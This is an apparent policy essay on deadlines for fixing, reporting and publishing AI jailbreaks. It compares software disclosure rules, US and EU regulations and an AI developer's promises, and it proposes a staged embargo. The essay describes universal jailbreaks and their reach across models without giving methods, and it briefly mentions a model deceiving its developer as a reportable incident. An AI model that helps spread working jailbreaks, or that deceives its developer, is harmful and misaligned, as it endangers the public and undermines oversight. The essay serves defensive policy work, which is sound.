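A developer can extend a deadline it sets itself, such as a 24-hour limit, more easily than one set by someone else. Outside deadlines can apply to fixing a flaw, reporting it to an authority, or publishing it. The main AI rules in the European Union, California and New York set no deadline for fixing a jailbreak, and developers rarely have to report one that has harmed nobody.

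### Project Zero's publication deadline

For more than a decade before joining Google's Project Zero, its researchers let vendors decide when to publish a flaw. Many fixes took over six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019), so the team switched to a fixed 90-day deadline. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the flaws the team reported, either before the deadline or within a short grace period.

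The team has changed the details of its disclosure policy several times. In 2020 it published every flaw on day 90, even if the vendor had fixed it much earlier. It hoped vendors would release patches sooner so that users had time to install them, but Willis (2021) saw no significant change. From 2021 the team withheld technical details for 30 days after a fix if the vendor had met the deadline. In July 2025 it also began announcing each flaw report within about a week of sending it to the vendor. According to Willis (2025), these notices give the vendor, product, report date and deadline, but nothing that would help an attacker find the flaw.

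On 13 November 2026, Project Zero returned to publishing flaws on day 90, whether or not the vendor has patched them. The deadline will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) attributes these changes to AI. Attackers are now more likely to find the same flaw during the embargo, and they can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding details for 30 days after the patch no longer protects users.

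AI has also increased the team's own workload. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it can't negotiate over each one. It has therefore dropped the grace period and no longer decides whether a flaw is fixed before publishing it. It has also dropped its rule that a variant of a reported flaw went into the old report and got no new deadline.

One exception is that if attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the vendor gets seven days to fix it. Google Project Zero can also delay publication to prevent very widespread harm, which it has done five times in 12 years, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. For example, the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown stayed secret for 216 days.

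Vendors had three main worries about a sudden move to a short deadline. They worried that attackers would learn of unfixed flaws while vendors were still speeding up their work. They also worried that vendors might fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more serious ones reported by other people, and that a vendor that couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying. Silvanovich says the team chose a gradual schedule that it considers challenging but realistic.

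### The US government's patching deadlines

On 10 June 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued *BOD 26-04* (2026), a legally binding order for civilian federal agencies to fix vulnerabilities on a schedule based on risk. The order doesn't cover national security systems. It uses the four questions about exploitation, exposure, automation and impact that CISA also uses to rate urgency.

In CERT/CC's table, five of the 16 possible combinations of answers lead to a three-day deadline, six to 14 days and three to 60 days. In the other two, the agency can wait for the next major upgrade. If attackers are known to have exploited a flaw, the deadline is never longer than 14 days.

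Tenable reports that when CISA tried the method at one large agency, only 1% of cases fell into the three-day group and over 60% could wait for an upgrade. An agency gets more time if it takes a machine off the public internet, and less if CISA learns that attackers are exploiting the flaw. A similar rule for jailbreaks could give a developer more time once it has restricted the dangerous capability to verified users.

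BOD 26-04 sets deadlines for fixes by the people who run software, not the company that makes it. An agency has to install Microsoft's patch within three days, but the directive doesn't require Microsoft to write one. The closest equivalent for AI would be an order requiring a cloud company to turn on a developer's new classifier within three days of receiving it.

The directive may still affect companies that sell to the government. Six days after it was issued, FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, announced that matching rules will become mandatory by 7 December 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). But CISA identifies flaws by their CVE numbers, which jailbreaks usually don't have, so the rules are unlikely to set a deadline for jailbreaks.

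It isn't clear what happens to an agency that misses a deadline. CISA's previous directive, from 2021, had no penalty, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

### Europe's 24-hour warning

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. They must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix is available. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives these deadlines. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notice.

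The duty covers products that were already on sale, although most of the Act's other requirements start on 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). The reporting period starts when the manufacturer learns of the attacks from any source. A customer's complaint or a news story is enough, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. A company subject to a rule like this would have good reason to monitor the safety reports it receives.

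The last deadline depends on the fix, so a manufacturer that takes a year to build one isn't late with its final report. From December 2027 the Act will also require manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities "without delay", but it doesn't set a number of days. The law firm Skadden expects the reporting duty to put more pressure on companies to fix flaws, according to its client alert *Get Ready* (2026). That seems likely, since an authority that has known about a flaw for a month can ask why it hasn't been fixed.

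A jailbreak that only a researcher has used doesn't trigger the 24-hour warning, because the duty applies only when a malicious actor is exploiting the flaw. A criminal's jailbreak might not trigger it either, because lawyers could dispute whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability under the Act, and whether a chatbot that people reach only through a website is a product.

### Rules for AI incidents

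The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Its reporting deadlines depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

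California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or a developer loses control of one, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. It doesn't cover a jailbreak unless serious harm follows.

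New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has a shorter deadline of 72 hours and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also covered a critical failure of a developer's controls, if the failure was clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A public jailbreak that helped people make biological weapons might have met that test before anyone was hurt. Hochul agreed to amendments that brought the law closer to California's, so a jailbreak that has caused no harm probably no longer counts.

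A jailbreak could still indirectly oblige a developer to act. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from the AI evaluation non-profit METR, shows what a company's policy might look like under the EU code and SB 53. A company using the draft would repeat its full risk assessment whenever there was a material change in the assumptions behind its decision that a model is safe enough. If the company had assumed that its safeguards would stop novices from getting help with weapons, a universal jailbreak would be such a change. The company would then have to add protections if it found the risk unacceptable, but the duty to reassess doesn't set a deadline for finishing a fix.

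The Frontier Model Forum argues that sharing near misses should remain voluntary, and that broad reporting duties would bury the serious cases under trivial ones. It also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if the authority expects a full analysis of the cause.

The second problem is easy to solve. The EU's 24-hour warning can be brief because the details come later, and a developer could report a jailbreak the same way. The first problem is a good reason to exempt minor jailbreaks from mandatory reporting, but not universal jailbreaks that help with weapons. If reporting those stays voluntary, the government will hear about them only when somebody chooses to tell it. Officials learned of Amazon's Fable 5 jailbreak without anyone being required to report it.

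### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic made three promises about response times when it brought back Fable 5. For the most severe class of jailbreak, it will "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations upon confirmation of severity". It is creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports at all hours. When someone identifies a significant jailbreak, Anthropic will quickly investigate it and notify the US government, then share the new safeguards for independent testing.

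The first promise covers only the most severe class of jailbreak, and Anthropic's example of that class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. The deadline runs from when Anthropic confirms how severe the jailbreak is, so a month of argument over the rating wouldn't break the promise. Anthropic promises only to start on a preliminary measure and sets no date for the lasting fix.

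The round-the-clock watch may do more to shorten ordinary exposure windows. A report that arrives on a Friday night would no longer wait until Monday, whatever its severity. A better promise would add a maximum time for rating a report, such as 24 hours, and one for finishing the fix at each severity level.

These promises are voluntary, but SB 53 could make them enforceable. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't. A response time in a company's framework would therefore be harder to abandon than one in a blog post, but this also gives companies a reason to leave response times out.

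The table compares the rules and Anthropic's promise.

| Rule | Deadline for | Clock starts when | Time allowed | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | Publishing | The team reports a flaw | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30; 7 if attackers are using it | Public details of an unfixed flaw |
| BOD 26-04 | Fixing, by federal agencies | Depends on the flaw and the machine | 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next major upgrade | Legally binding; the previous directive had no penalty |
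| Cyber Resilience Act | Telling authorities | The manufacturer learns of active exploitation | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix | Fines up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, probably from December 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Telling authorities | The developer learns its model was involved in a serious incident | 2 to 15 days | Fines under the AI Act, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
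| SB 53 | Telling authorities | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Telling authorities | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Anthropic's promise | Starting a first mitigation | Anthropic confirms the most severe rating | "Immediately" | None |

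### How long to keep a jailbreak secret

Since no law sets a date for the fix, the finder's threat to publish is one of the few outside pressures on a developer. Bounties that forbid publication even after a fix remove that pressure. The clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would set a limited embargo with "reasonable time to fix". They point out that embargoes in software used to last a few months and that finders could tell other affected companies in the meantime, but they don't propose a number of days.

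Project Zero's experience before it had deadlines supports setting them, as does the risk that a frustrated finder will publish anyway. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities, and they blame this kind of outcome on companies that make legal threats or break promises.

The case for a short embargo is that developers can often fix hosted models within days and other people may already have the jailbreak. If Project Zero thinks 30 days is enough for software that millions of people have to update, the same period should be enough for most classifiers. Even if Google is right that a model needs long-term work, an embargo only has to last until the developer blocks the reported method.

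The best reason for a longer embargo is that a jailbreak may also work on other developers' models. Suppose one works on six companies' models, and each company has an independent 90% chance of fixing it within 30 days. The chance that all six finish in time is 53%, so if the finder publishes on day 30, there is a 47% chance that at least one model is still vulnerable.

Telling every company on the same day would help. CERT/CC didn't do this with the two jailbreaks it published in April 2025. Project Zero normally shares its reports only with the vendor, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. But it reports to whoever is responsible for the fix, and each AI developer is responsible for its own model.

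An embargo can't wait for downloaded copies of open-weight models, though, or it would never end.

Another reason to delay publication after a fix is to give testers time to try variants of the jailbreak before attackers can study the original. Attackers have no patch to read when the model is hosted, so a week or two of silence after the fix is more useful for a jailbreak than for an ordinary software flaw.

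However, each new variant shouldn't start a new embargo. If it did, a developer could keep the whole subject secret indefinitely, because someone can nearly always find another variant. Project Zero's old variant rule would prevent this, but it could also put a working variant into a report that was already public. It would be safer to publish how long the problem has lasted by the first report's deadline, and to withhold the variant until it no longer works.

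#### Publishing in stages

Project Zero publishes everything when its deadline passes, whether or not the vendor has a fix. It argues that this hardly helps attackers, because a typical report describes only one part of an attack and the rest takes a lot of skilled work. Most attackers who could do that work could also find another flaw. This argument doesn't apply to a universal jailbreak, which may work as soon as someone pastes it in. Publishing an unfixed one to punish a slow developer would mostly endanger other people.

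A finder or clearing house could instead publish in stages, starting with the kind of notice that Project Zero has used since 2025:

| What to publish | When |
|---|---|
| That a report exists, who received it and when | Within a week |
| The type of harm and whether each developer has a tested fix | 30 days after the report |
| A general description of the method | Two weeks after the main hosted models have tested fixes, and no earlier than day 30 |
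| The full prompt | Once it no longer works on any major hosted model, if researchers need it |
| Dangerous answers | Never |

The 30-day limit is a judgment based on the few known repair times and Project Zero's planned deadline. It limits how long a jailbreak is kept secret, and is far too long to leave a weapons jailbreak working without an interim mitigation. If attackers are already using the jailbreak, seven days would be more suitable for the second stage, as it is for software.

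A notice without the method could put pressure on a developer because customers, journalists and governments, who currently see almost nothing, would be able to see it. That pressure may be too little, since a company that ignores a detailed email about chemical weapons may also ignore a line in a public list. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the clearing house could also provide the basis for mandatory repair times. A regulator could then require an interim mitigation when a developer missed the 30 days, which would be a much better penalty than releasing the prompt.

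Another objection is that even a general description may be enough for a skilled person to rebuild the jailbreak. This is a good reason to wait for the fix before publishing the description. Waiting much longer after the fix would mainly keep the description from other developers and defenders, who could use it to test their own models.

Vendors' worry about misplaced priorities applies to jailbreaks too. If every report had the same deadline, a developer might rush to fix a jailbreak that produces insults while a more dangerous one found by its own staff waited. Silvanovich defends equal deadlines by arguing that a flaw's severity doesn't change the chance that attackers will find it. Equal deadlines work for Project Zero because it reports only serious flaws. But jailbreaks can elicit anything from swearing to help with nerve agents, so a clearing house should set a minimum severity and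 apply the 30-day deadline only to jailbreaks that meet it. Finders could publish the rest whenever they liked.
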